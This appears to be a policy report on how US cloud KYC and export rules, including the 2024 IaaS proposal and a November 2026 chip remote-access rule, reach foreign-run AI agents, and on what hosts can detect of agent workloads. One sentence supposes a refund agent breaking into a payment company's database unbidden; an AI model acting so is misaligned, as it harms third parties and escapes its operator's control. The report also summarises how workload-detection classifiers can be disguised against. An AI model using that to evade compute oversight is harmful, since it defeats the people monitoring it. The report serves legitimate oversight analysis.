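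Oddly, the draft would also require a company that rents out servers to report a qualifying fine-tuning job done through its model API, while a competitor that sells only access to models would not have to. The draft requires "each U.S. IaaS provider" to report any covered transaction it knows about, and it defines a transaction as nearly any transfer of value, whether or not an IaaS product is involved. The Department may have intended a broader duty, because two of the draft's examples call the company that does the training simply "a U.S. person", but the duty as written names only IaaS providers.

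### When the operator is not a foreign account holder

The proposal mostly leaves out US operators, because the draft regulations stop applying to an account once the host determines that the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. A travel agency in Ohio could run a thousand agents on its account and the regulations still would not apply. Under the preamble, the host would still collect the agency's details, but it would have to verify them only if the agency gained a foreign beneficial owner or resold part of the account to a foreigner. However, the draft regulations' minimum recordkeeping requirements cover only foreign customers and owners, so the host might have little on file if the agency's agents later caused harm.

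An American company can also run an agent for a foreign client. If a consultancy in Ohio operated the Lisbon studio's refund agent from its own account, the host's customer would be the consultancy. The host would not have to identify the studio, because the studio neither owns the consultancy nor rents a machine. The report on training was wider in this respect, covering transactions "for, or on behalf of" a foreign person.

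If the studio rents its server from a reseller in Singapore that uses a US host, the reseller would have to verify the studio. If the Singapore company sells finished agents instead of servers, its clients can't run their own software, so it is probably not a reseller under the draft. The US host would then verify the Singapore company as an ordinary foreign customer, and nobody would have to verify its clients.

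It is unclear how the proposal would apply to longer chains of resellers. In the preamble, the Bureau describes a foreign reseller as a foreign person with an account at a US provider. If the Singapore company supplied a second reseller in Jakarta, which rented a server to the studio, the Jakarta company would have no such account. The Singapore company would have to verify the Jakarta company, but perhaps no one would have to verify the studio. Enforcement would be indirect even in a short chain. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out that the government would have to rely on the US host, because the proposal gave it no direct means of enforcing the rules against foreign resellers. BSA commented that hosts can't see into a reseller's environment.

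An agent can also fill in the sign-up form itself. The draft defines a "person" as either an individual, meaning a natural person, or an entity, meaning a company, trust, group or other organisation. An agent is neither, so it can't be the customer. If the studio's agent rents another server, the customer is the studio, and the host would have to verify the studio and its beneficial owners. If the agent acts for nobody, the host has no customer to verify. The draft has no rule for this case, but the host could not form a reasonable belief about the customer's identity, and it would need procedures for when to refuse such an account.

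The same definitions limit what the government could do after an attack. The draft defines malicious cyber activity by the effect it seeks to have on computers or information, whether a human or an agent carries it out. But a special measure against a particular customer requires a *foreign person* with a pattern of obtaining US services "for use in" such activity. That requirement fits a criminal who tells an agent to break into hospitals, but it fits poorly if the studio's refund agent breaks into a payment company's database when no one at the studio wanted it to.

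### "Obtaining or using" a large model

One sentence in the preamble suggests a much wider duty. In discussing penalties, the Bureau said that a host would commit a violation if it failed to tell the Department about a covered transaction that it knew of, or should have known of, and that might lead to a customer "obtaining or using" a large AI model of the relevant kind. Running an agent is a way of using a model. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Proposes Rulemaking on Infrastructure as a Service, Artificial Intelligence* repeats the phrase in its list of example violations. A host that relied on such a summary could easily conclude that it had to report foreign customers who ran large models.

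The draft regulations contain no such duty. Section 7.308 defines a covered transaction as one that results or could result in training. Section 7.309 lists the prohibited acts, including failure to submit required reports, and civil penalties apply only to those acts. Neither section contains the words "obtaining or using".

The regulations would govern over the preamble, which can help a court interpret an ambiguous regulation but can't create a duty that the regulation lacks. Here the regulation is fairly clear, and so is the rest of the preamble, which describes the reports as covering "instances of training runs by foreign persons". Order 14110 also called for a report when a foreign person used a US host "to train" a model.

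The sentence can be reconciled with the regulations because it concerns a *covered* transaction, which by definition involves training. A customer who trains a model also obtains one and can then use it. The Department was most likely describing the result of a training run, without much care for how the sentence would read on its own.

If the Department had meant to cover use, the duty would have been close to unlimited. Any foreign customer with a rented server might use a large model through someone else's API, and the host would have had to guess which customers did.

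### What an extension would need

The Department could do some of this under Order 13984, which remains in force. It could finish the identification rule, which would cover most foreign operators who rent machines even if the rule never mentioned agents. It could also say in the final rule whether a managed service counts as IaaS when its agent writes and runs programs. It could require hosts that want an exemption from identifying their customers to include red flags for agents that attack other computers in their abuse programs. These measures all concern foreign customers or malicious cyber activity, so they stay close to the order's purpose.

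Covering model APIs would be harder. The draft's definition of an IaaS product comes from the order, so the Department could clarify the words "not predefined" but could hardly remove them. The President could change the definition with a new order.

Requiring reports on agents would probably take a new order too, even if the requirement covered only foreign operators. The proposal would have let the Department update its technical conditions through interpretive rules, but those conditions determine which models count, so updating them could not make running a model count as training. Of the two orders behind the proposal, BSA described Order 13984 as aimed at the misuse of US cloud services, and Order 14110 as intended partly to manage their legitimate use for training AI. Reports on every large foreign agent would mostly concern legitimate use, and Trump has revoked Order 14110, which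 dealt with that use.

The regulations would also have to define an agent and an operator, and state which agents a host must report. The new report would need different questions, because the 2024 form's questions about the training run and the protection of the model's weights would reveal little about an agent that runs a model anyone can download. It would be more useful to ask for the model's name, the tools the agent can use, and a contact who can stop it. The 15-day deadline would need to be shorter, since an agent can finish its work in minutes.

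The Department would most clearly need Congress if it wanted hosts to verify US operators. IEEPA, the emergency powers law behind the proposal, covers threats that come wholly or substantially from abroad, and Order 13984 directs the Department to have hosts verify *foreign* persons. The draft regulations cite one other order as authority, Order 13873. Gibson Dunn describes the regulations under that order as a power to block certain technology transactions involving "foreign adversaries". None of these gives the Department an obvious basis for requiring a host to verify the Ohio travel agency.

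The Department could reply that hosts have to check Americans to find out which customers are foreign. The draft relies on this argument, but it justifies checks only until the host knows that a customer is American. A rule that made hosts verify all US operators so that investigators could trace harmful agents at home would have a different purpose and would probably need a new statute. The Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, already considered some of the authority in the 2024 proposal "extralegal".

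Congress might also have to act before hosts could report on agents of any nationality. The Stored Communications Act restricts what providers of remote computing services may disclose about their customers to the government. BSA argued that the training report appeared to conflict with the Act. By BSA's account, the government needs at least a subpoena for basic details such as a customer's name and means of payment, a court order for other records, and a warrant for the content of communications. In CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), several trade associations asked the government to clarify how the proposal would interact with the Act.

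The conflict is less of a problem for identification, because the host mostly keeps customers' files until someone presents the required legal document. It would be worse for a report on agents, because an account of what an agent did could include the messages it sent, which are content, and the Department can't override a statute by regulation. The Act allows disclosure with the customer's consent, so hosts might be able to put consent in their contracts, but BSA thought none of the exceptions covered the reports in the proposal.

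BSA suggested that foreign customers report their own large-scale computing to the government, and that the host check that they have done so. The same arrangement could work for agents: the operator would register the agent, and the host would ask for proof of registration before renting out the machine. This would largely avoid the problem with the Act, because the host would not be disclosing its customer's records. But it would depend on operators admitting that they run an agent, unless the host had some way of finding out.

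## What a cloud host can see of an agent workload

A host knows who pays for a machine, how long the customer keeps it and roughly how heavily the customer uses it. It seldom knows what the customer's software is doing. In recent experiments, researchers have distinguished training a model from running one, using signs such as the chips' power use. Those experiments didn't try to distinguish agents from chatbots, which a host would have to do if a law covered only customers who run agents.

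### Four layers of visibility

| Layer | Examples | Does the host have it? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and billing | Name, card, login addresses, machines rented, hours | Yes, by default | Customers can give false personal details |
| Resource use | Chip utilisation, power, traffic between machines | Mostly, though only some hosts collect readings from each chip | Customers can change the pattern, usually at a cost in speed |
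| Network metadata | Addresses contacted, volume, timing | Volume yes, the rest if the host chooses to log it | Many kinds of software contact the same addresses |
| Content | Prompts, tool calls, files | Not normally | Contract, encryption, confidential computing |

Heim and colleagues used the privacy policies of six hosts, and interviews with six commercial providers in late 2023 and early 2024, to work out much of what hosts collect. Hosts already recorded when customers logged in, from what type of device and in what language. Customers can falsify much of this, but they can hardly falsify the amount of hardware on their bill, because a customer who needs eight GPUs has to order eight.

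Hosts measure power use and the traffic between machines to keep their data centres running. Some also measure how busy each AI chip is and how fast data moves in and out of its memory. Hosts meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, and sometimes charge for it. Their equipment must read the destination of every packet to deliver it, so a host could log which addresses a machine contacts and when. Encryption hides the contents of a message, but not where it goes, how long it is or when the machine sent it.

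The first barrier to a host reading an agent's content is usually the contract with the customer. According to Heim and colleagues, hosts do not access customers' data without permission unless they must do so to keep the cluster healthy or the law compels them. On an ordinary rented machine, however, the host is still technically able to read the data. Encryption protects an agent's prompts on the way to the machine, but the software there has to decrypt them before using them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that during inference the prompts, the outputs and the model's weights all sit unencrypted in the host's memory, where anyone with enough control over the machine can read them.

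Confidential computing enforces the promise in hardware. The processor keeps the customer's data encrypted in memory and on the links between chips, so the host can run the work but can't read or alter it. Intel and Nvidia sell chips with this feature, which slows inference somewhat. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured an overhead that fell from 38 to 11 percent as the input grew from 32 to 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Agents usually send much longer inputs, so they may lose less speed.

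Customers have ordinary reasons to use confidential computing despite its drawbacks. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) gives the example of an insurer that processes health records with a model in the cloud. A host therefore can't treat the use of confidential computing as a sign of wrongdoing. The host can also still see most of what it could before in the other three layers, because it has to bill the customer, power the machine and deliver its packets.

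A customer could also use confidential computing to disclose more. Heim and colleagues describe how the hardware could confirm a chosen fact about a workload, such as which evaluation a developer ran on a model, without revealing the code or data. An operator might use the same method to prove which harness it runs. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested these techniques in commercial use.

### How much computing an agent uses

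Heim and colleagues propose using records that hosts mostly already have to work out how much computing a customer used and what type of work it was. They call the first task compute accounting. In its simplest form, the host multiplies the number of rented chips by each chip's maximum speed, the length of the rental, and an assumed rate of use. They estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations needs about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 34 percent of full speed. That estimate is on the high side. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second at full speed, 60,000 of them would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at the 34 percent rate.

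A host can estimate a customer's computation more closely by taking measurements. Counters on the chips record how many instructions the chips execute, and the host can also measure the flow of data through memory, the traffic between machines and the power they draw. Power doesn't rise in proportion to the work done, so the host would need to calibrate it for each type of chip. Whichever measurements the host uses, the result is an upper limit for any one job, because the customer may have split the total computation among several.

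How much would a single agent add to these accounts? A common rule of thumb is that a model performs two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, one multiplication and one addition. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and only these active parameters count. Take a model with 49 billion active parameters and an agent that processes 10 million tokens a day, input and output together:

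- Each token needs 2 × 49 billion operations, or about 10^11.
- Ten million tokens need about 10^18 operations a day.
- Over a year this comes to about 3.6 × 10^20 operations.
- A training run of 10^26 operations therefore equals about 280,000 such agents running for a year.

Ten million tokens a day is a lot for an agent running office errands, but not for a coding agent. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (2026) lists records from coding agents in real use, with 83 requests per session and an input of 154,000 tokens. If 154,000 is the average per request, an agent reads nearly 13 million tokens in one session. The travel agency's agent, which rebooks a flight in a few short rounds, would need a tiny fraction of that.

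The sum also assumes that every token is computed in full, which overstates the computation most agents need. Because the harness resends the whole task record with each request, the serving software can cache its earlier calculations and reuse them. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, found that with effective caching agents reuse most of their input tokens from one request to the next. If nine tenths of the tokens needed almost no computation, it would take about 2.8 million agent-years to match the training run. The rule of thumb also leaves out the work of relating each token to all those before it, which grows with the length of the record. Including that work would raise the estimate for each agent, as would assuming a larger model. None of these corrections brings one agent's computation close to that of a frontier training run.

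The simple form of compute accounting would overstate the agent's use. Suppose the game studio in Lisbon rents eight GPUs for a year because the model won't fit on fewer. At 10^15 operations per second each, those chips could perform about 2.5 × 10^23 operations, some 700 times what one agent needs. From the bill alone, the host can't tell whether the studio runs one agent on nearly idle chips or serves thousands of players. Readings from the chips would let the host distinguish these cases, but it still couldn't tell whether the work came from an agent.

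### Telling training from inference

In the second task, workload classification, a host can first ignore every customer who hasn't rented enough chips for frontier training. It then checks the rest for signs of a large training run: steady chip use, regular data exchanges between chips and little outside traffic. The host would also ask customers what they intend to run, compare their answers with its readings, and investigate where the two differ or the classifier's result is uncertain.

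Heim and colleagues cite earlier research in which classifiers told ten types of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy. They warn that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high for reports to a regulator. At that rate, a host with 100,000 jobs would misjudge 5,000. The researchers in those studies also mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, so real customers' jobs would be more varied.

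Later experiments are more thorough, although they too use jobs that the researchers set up. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips provide without slowing down, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work such as rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy.

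The classifier wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the work that wasn't training. If customers used 100 of a host's 10,000 GPUs for training, it would flag about 99 of those and about 300 of the others, so three out of four alarms would be false. Rahman and Tajdari say a host could raise the threshold to flag fewer legitimate customers, but it would then miss more training. When they used knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier to disguise training, the detection rate for unfamiliar disguises fell to between 43 and 87 percent. They tested no more than eight GPUs at a time and did not test a model serving many users at once, which is how most commercial inference works.

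Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 traces of five seconds each, covering 17 language models and 25 other workloads, and sorted them into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Training was distinguishable mainly by the step that updates the model's weights, which inference lacks. The method is meant for an inspector who doesn't trust the data centre's owner. A host checking its tenants has physical access and can trust the chips' own readings more than an inspector could, so it has less reason to put a probe on every GPU.

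A power meter for the whole building would be cheaper. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a method that looks for the rhythm of large training runs, in which the chips alternate about once a second between computing and exchanging results. The method found at least 96 percent of undisguised runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, but the test used simulated power data. Because the method detects only the rhythm, other work with a similar cycle also sets it off, which could include an agent service that sends its requests in regular bursts.

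*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. The method records a GPU's current during the work an operator has declared, then flags anything that looks different. On one H200 with a small model, it caught all 188 episodes of training interleaved with declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

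This approach might suit a rule under which operators declare their agents, because the host could check that the machine does only what the customer said it would. But it depends on a complete and honest recording. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recordings, the monitor's alarm was on for almost all of the idle time. An agent that used an unfamiliar tool, or waited longer than usual for an answer, might cause similar alarms. Including too much in the recordings is worse because nobody notices the error. When they contained a small amount of training, the monitor could miss hidden training while raising no alarm on declared work.

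All four experiments target hidden training. Regulation has had a similar focus, and according to *Beyond Training* (2026), its rules have so far applied to the computing used to train a model. The experiments' classifiers would label a hosted agent "inference" without distinguishing it from other inference workloads. Even that label may become less reliable, since training and inference may become harder to tell apart as they converge, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

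### Telling an agent from a chatbot

An agent leaves a pattern in the activity of the chips that run its model. They work until the model requests a tool, then wait while the tool runs. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a server with two GPUs, where a 27-billion-parameter model worked through 50 programming tasks, one at a time. Together, the GPUs drew about 800 watts while the model produced text and about 150 watts while it waited. The server's CPUs stayed busy during the waits because nearly half of the tool calls were operating system commands, which often started programs or ran tests.

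The same two GPUs together drew between 662 and 802 watts when they answered ordinary chat prompts, depending on how many arrived per second. When they ran the agent, they averaged 785 watts over the whole experiment, well within that range. If they really alternated between 800 and 150 watts, they can have spent only 2 or 3 percent of the time at the lower level. A host that looked at hourly averages would see no difference between the agent and chat. To see the drops in power, it would need a reading every second or so, and Luo and colleagues did not test whether a classifier could use such readings.

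The pattern also depends on how people use the agent. The agent in that experiment never had to wait for a person. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examines a day's records from three applications in real use, including a coding agent with about 35,000 sessions, and reports that sessions spent far more time idle than working, partly because users had to think or give approval. A chatbot with a single user also pauses between messages. When many agents share a model, the serving software fills one agent's pauses with another's requests, so the chips may never be idle. Batch inference, in which a customer runs a model on many documents without waiting for anyone, would look much the same as a busy agent service.

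The closest thing to a test within inference is WAVE, a system discussed by Rahman and Tajdari, which distinguished families of inference work with 87 to 93 percent accuracy. It read detailed counters for each small program on the chip, which made the work at least 12 times slower. A host could not keep slowing paying customers' work that much. The families WAVE distinguished also were not agents and chatbots.

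The difference is much clearer in the records of the serving software, the program that passes requests to the model. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* lists one large set of chats in which a conversation had 2.3 turns on average and an input of 1,400 tokens, compared with 83 turns and 154,000 tokens for the coding agents mentioned above. But another set of coding-agent records, covering only two hours, averaged 1.6 turns, fewer than the chats.

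*AGFT* (2025) shows that software can distinguish kinds of inference work without reading prompts, using seven measurements such as how many tokens the model processes at once and how full its cache is. The host gets these measurements if it runs the serving software itself, but not if the customer installs that software on rented GPUs.

A cloud host might learn from network traffic what it can't learn from the chips. Many model services send their answers a piece at a time, so the size of each encrypted packet reveals the length of a word or so. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reviews attacks that exploit this, including one that reconstructed 27 percent of a chatbot's responses and inferred the topic of 53 percent. In other work, a classifier recognised which agent had produced a stretch of traffic with an F1 score of 0.866, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. *A Large-Scale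 Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) computed 176 statistics from each traffic recording, such as the direction, size and timing of packets, and reliably recognised which of ten models had answered.

A host sits on the path between a customer's machine and the internet, so it could collect the same data as these eavesdroppers. Identifying agents would be harder for a host, because the researchers chose from a known list of agents or models, while a host's customers may run any software, most of which has nothing to do with AI. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), which identifies agents from traffic between a user and an agent service, also chose test questions to match each agent's specialty. When asked arbitrary questions, agents often produced generic exchanges that were hard to tell apart. The results show that a host could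 learn something about agents from encrypted traffic, but nobody has yet measured how well this would work across a host's whole customer base.

### A rented machine that calls a model elsewhere

Under arrangement A, the travel agency's host has the agency's account details and sees a nearly idle machine. Even if the agent processed 10 million tokens a day, at roughly four characters per token it would exchange only about 40 megabytes of text, about as much data as a minute of high-definition video.

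If the host logs addresses, it can see that the machine contacts a model provider, an airline and a payment company. This narrows the search but doesn't prove that the agency runs an agent, since a florist with a chatbot on its website contacts the same model provider. The order of the calls might reveal more, because an agent tends to alternate between the model and other services. Its requests may also get longer during a task as the harness adds each result to the record, unless the model provider stores the record for it. A host could test these signs, which are plausible but not established.

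The clearest sign of an agent would be inside the machine. *Detecting Shadow AI*, which deals with unapproved agents on companies' own computers, suggests a detection rule for programs that contact a model provider and then open a command line. A company can install software on its employees' laptops to watch for this. A cloud host normally sees a customer's rented machine only from the outside, so it would have to install such software inside the machine, where the customer controls what runs.

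A coding agent is easier for a cloud host to notice than the agency's agent because it runs programs and tests on the rented machine. This makes the processor work in bursts, as Luo and colleagues found on their server. But automated testing at any software company also produces bursts of processor activity.

### A model on rented GPUs

Under arrangement B, the studio's host can measure much more, and the experiments above suggest it could usually recognise the work as inference. It might also estimate how many operations the model performs and tell from memory use whether the model is large or small.

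The host sees less network traffic than under arrangement A, because the harness and the model are on the same machine. The prompts never cross the host's network, and there are no calls to a model provider to reveal that an agent is running. Only the tool calls leave the machine. If the agent handles refunds, the host might see connections to a payment company and a mail service, as it would for any online shop. The prompts are in the machine's memory, where the host could read them if it broke its contract and the studio had not turned on confidential computing.

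Some services on rented GPUs give the host a closer view. AWS lets customers deploy models they have built from its own Nova family. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes automated classifiers that check the inputs and outputs of these deployments for harmful content. AWS does not store the text, and no employee reviews it. AWS can run these checks because it supplies the model as well as the machine. They would be much harder to run on a model that the studio had downloaded and installed itself.

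### A managed agent service

Under arrangement C, the host doesn't need to detect agents, because the customer has bought a service for running them. How much the host records depends on the product and the customer's choices. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, from AWS, is one of the better-documented examples.

By default, AWS provides measurements for each session, meaning one continuous interaction between a user and an agent. It also meters usage for billing and reports processor and memory use for each agent endpoint (the address at which users reach the agent). A host could learn from such data how many sessions a customer's agents hold, how long they last and when their number suddenly rises, but not what the agents do.

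Recording each step takes more work from the customer. To get the full range of data, AWS tells customers to add monitoring code to their agents, and they must complete a one-time setup before they can view detailed traces. Logs for an agent's memory are also off until the customer turns them on. The resulting record can be very complete. According to Jinno (2026), in *[Update] I tried out the new feature*, AWS began combining each agent's traces, prompts and program output in a single log in July 2026.

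The customer can also send the traces elsewhere. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, gives instructions for turning off AWS's default route and sending an agent's traces to OpenObserve's service instead. A law that relied on the host having step-by-step logs would therefore have to require customers to keep them there or require the host to make its own.

Customers use these logs to find faults in their agents. AWS stores the logs on its machines, but its employees won't necessarily notice when an agent starts to attack a hospital. A host may find such logs most useful after an attack, when it has a reason and the authority to read them.

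Abuse monitoring is closer to active supervision. Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for calling models from various developers, uses classifiers to look for harmful content and repeated violations. In an April 2026 version of its documentation, AWS described this as fully automated, with no human review of inputs or outputs. The August version for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, says AWS "may also store or review model inputs or outputs" in certain limited circumstances. It still describes a design of "zero operator access", subject to conditions that vary by model. The two versions cover different parts of AWS's cloud, so they don't prove that the policy changed. The limits on human review may instead depend on which part of the cloud and which model a customer uses.

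A classifier for harmful content may also miss a harmful agent. An instruction to delete files contains no violent or abusive language, and whether it does damage depends on whose files they are. To judge this, the host would need the agent's instructions and permissions as well as the text of each step.

### What the model provider sees

Under arrangement A, the model provider sees most of what the host can't, because the whole task record and every tool request pass through its servers. The provider can also recognise the loop. In the coding agents that *CacheWise* (2026) examined, one user message set off a chain of requests and tool calls, whereas a chat would have ended after one answer. *SMetric* (2026) analysed two hours of requests to a commercial coding-agent service on two large clusters. Its records show whether a human or the agent triggered each request, but the requests were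 not labelled by session, so the researchers had to reconstruct the sessions afterwards. However, the provider doesn't see everything. It sees that the model asked to book the 14:05 flight, but it learns whether the booking happened only if the harness sends back the result. It may also know only a reseller, not the travel agency. The company that developed the model may see nothing if another company serves it. AWS, for example, runs other developers' models in accounts that those developers can't access, although it may share its classifiers' results with them.

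## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to AI chips

A US export rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires companies that supply advanced AI chips, and data centres outside the United States that use them, to find out whether large amounts of computing power go to companies from China and other listed countries. Unlike the 2024 proposal, the rule is binding. It relies on the number of chips a customer rents, which a host can determine far more easily than what the customer runs on them. It covers access to chips whether the customer uses them to train models or run agents.

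The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" as an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication while BIS was still collecting comments. According to BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing chip restrictions.

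### Renting chips that companies could not buy

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent chips located in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as companies built data centres there to serve customers in China. Some of the chips probably went on to China illegally, but renting seemed to make smuggling unnecessary.

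In October 2023, BIS barred exports of these chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The rule did not specify whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on it. BIS's general advice on cloud computing suggested that it was not. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's earlier statement that "providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. BIS reasoned that a host ships no hardware, software or technology to its customer.

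Renting also went largely unnoticed. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud, and this came out only when Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a Center for a New American Security commentary in Issues in Science and Technology, uses the case to argue for KYC rules at cloud hosts. An identity check would have shown Amazon who the customer was, but would not by itself have stopped the rental, because it was doubtful that any law forbade it. The commentary therefore also calls for new export controls.

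The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance* (2026). The Senate was considering it that spring but had not passed it when BIS issued its own rule in November.

BIS now says the gap was smaller than companies believed. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the rule's preamble, in which BIS says that the 2023 control always covered chips bought on behalf of a Chinese company, and chips in a data centre where such a company remotely used more than half of the computing power. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. National Law Review calls BIS's claim surprising and retroactive. Even under BIS's reading, a Chinese company could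 have rented 40 percent of a very large data centre without triggering the 2023 control. The new rule sets an absolute limit instead of a share.

### When a company needs a licence

The main provision, section 744.24, requires a licence to export advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre if the supplier knows that it provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP "to or for" companies from listed countries. TPP, or total processing performance, is the export rules' measure of a chip's computing power, and aggregate TPP is the sum over many chips. A company is from a listed country if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the full list: Macau and more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela.

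The duty continues after the sale. Suppose a data centre in Finland buys 2,000 H100 chips for European customers, and a year later a company from Shenzhen asks to rent 1,000 of them. Although the chips would not move, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Finland, and the data centre needs a licence for it. WilmerHale points out that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and that data centres owned by US companies are not exempt.

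BIS counts capacity across "linked data centers", so dividing the rental among several buildings does not lower the total. Linked data centers are sites whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. Most large cloud services work roughly this way.

The Shenzhen company cannot avoid the rule by putting another firm between itself and the data centre. According to the preamble, computing power is also "for" a company from a listed country when the data centre's customer trains models for that company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. Suppliers and data centres therefore need to know something about their customers' customers. In *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that some hosts will have to renegotiate contracts to get this information.

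Data centres that already served companies from listed countries got 90 days. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates that they must hold a licence, not just have applied for one, by 17 February 2027. This deadline applies to anyone providing a "significant volume" of computing power, which the rule does not define. Katten and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) take it to mean the 12 million threshold, which is the obvious reading.

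BIS decides on applications case by case, so crossing the threshold does not trigger a ban. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had already replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for direct exports to China and Macau of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips, subject to conditions.

A data centre needs no licence for computing power that it provides only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products an online shop displays, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The software must only rank, filter or suggest existing products, services or content. Systems that generate text, images or code do not qualify, so an agent built on a language model could not use the exemption even if it only recommended products. Katten also found a contradiction over how long the exemption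 lasts. The regulation sets no end date, but the preamble suggests that operators serving recommender systems need a licence after 90 days.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them there. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports.

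### What suppliers and data centres must find out

The KYC duty is in a note to section 744.24. A supplier that wants to show it did not know of a prohibited use must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers and be able to give it to BIS. The checks must establish whether persons in a listed country directly or indirectly own or control any customer.

If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, and the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping. A data centre that knows too little about its customers may therefore be unable to buy chips, whereas under the 2024 proposal a host could be excused from reporting because of what it didn't know.

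BIS can rely on Nvidia's distributors to make a host in Finland check its customers, without inspecting the host itself, because distributors risk penalties if they sell to a host that keeps poor records. Hosts have a strong commercial reason to comply, since a data centre needs a steady supply of new chips to stay competitive. Suppliers that ship without a licence must also warn the recipient that a later change to a restricted use would require one.

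Under this rule, a data centre mainly needs to know where a customer's owners are, unlike a bank, whose identification program establishes who the customer is. None of the law firms describes a required list of documents, a record-keeping period, or a duty to verify the identity of a customer with no connection to a listed country.

The rule also requires checks on a wider group than it restricts. The licence requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but the checks cover any ownership or control by persons in a listed country, and the passages the law firms quote set no minimum share. If an investor in Shanghai owned 10 percent of the Lisbon game studio, a Finnish host might have to record this, although the studio would still be a Portuguese company. Holland & Knight suspects that BIS means to read "ultimate parent" broadly enough to include control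 without ownership. Jones Day goes further and says the licence requirement itself covers entities that people in listed countries own or control, but the wording the other firms quote from section 744.24 is narrower.

### The threshold in chips and in agents

TPP multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 990 times 16 is roughly 15,800. National Law Review uses the exact figure of 15,832 and converts the threshold for several products:

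| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Four racks of Nvidia's B300 chips are a small installation for an AI company. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the TPP of those four racks. BIS stopped enforcing that rule in 2025 and has now formally rescinded it.

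The threshold is far below what frontier training needs. In 16-bit arithmetic, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second, less than 1 percent of the cluster size in the 2024 proposal's interim conditions. Chips at the threshold would take more than four years at full speed to perform 10^26 operations. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS cites the training of advanced models as a main concern, but a limit this low also covers much ordinary commercial inference.

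If these chips ran at 34 percent of full speed, the rate that Heim and colleagues assumed for training, they would perform about 2.2 × 10^22 operations a day. That is enough for about 22,000 of the heavy agents from the earlier calculation, which each need about 10^18 operations a day.

That number is calculated rather than measured on a working service, and it could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Generating text one token at a time tends to leave more of a chip's capacity idle than training does. At 5 percent of full speed, the same chips would support about 3,000 agents. If caching saved nine tenths of the work, the original estimate would rise to about 220,000. In each case, a company could run thousands of busy agents before crossing the threshold on its own.

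### Data centres inside the United States

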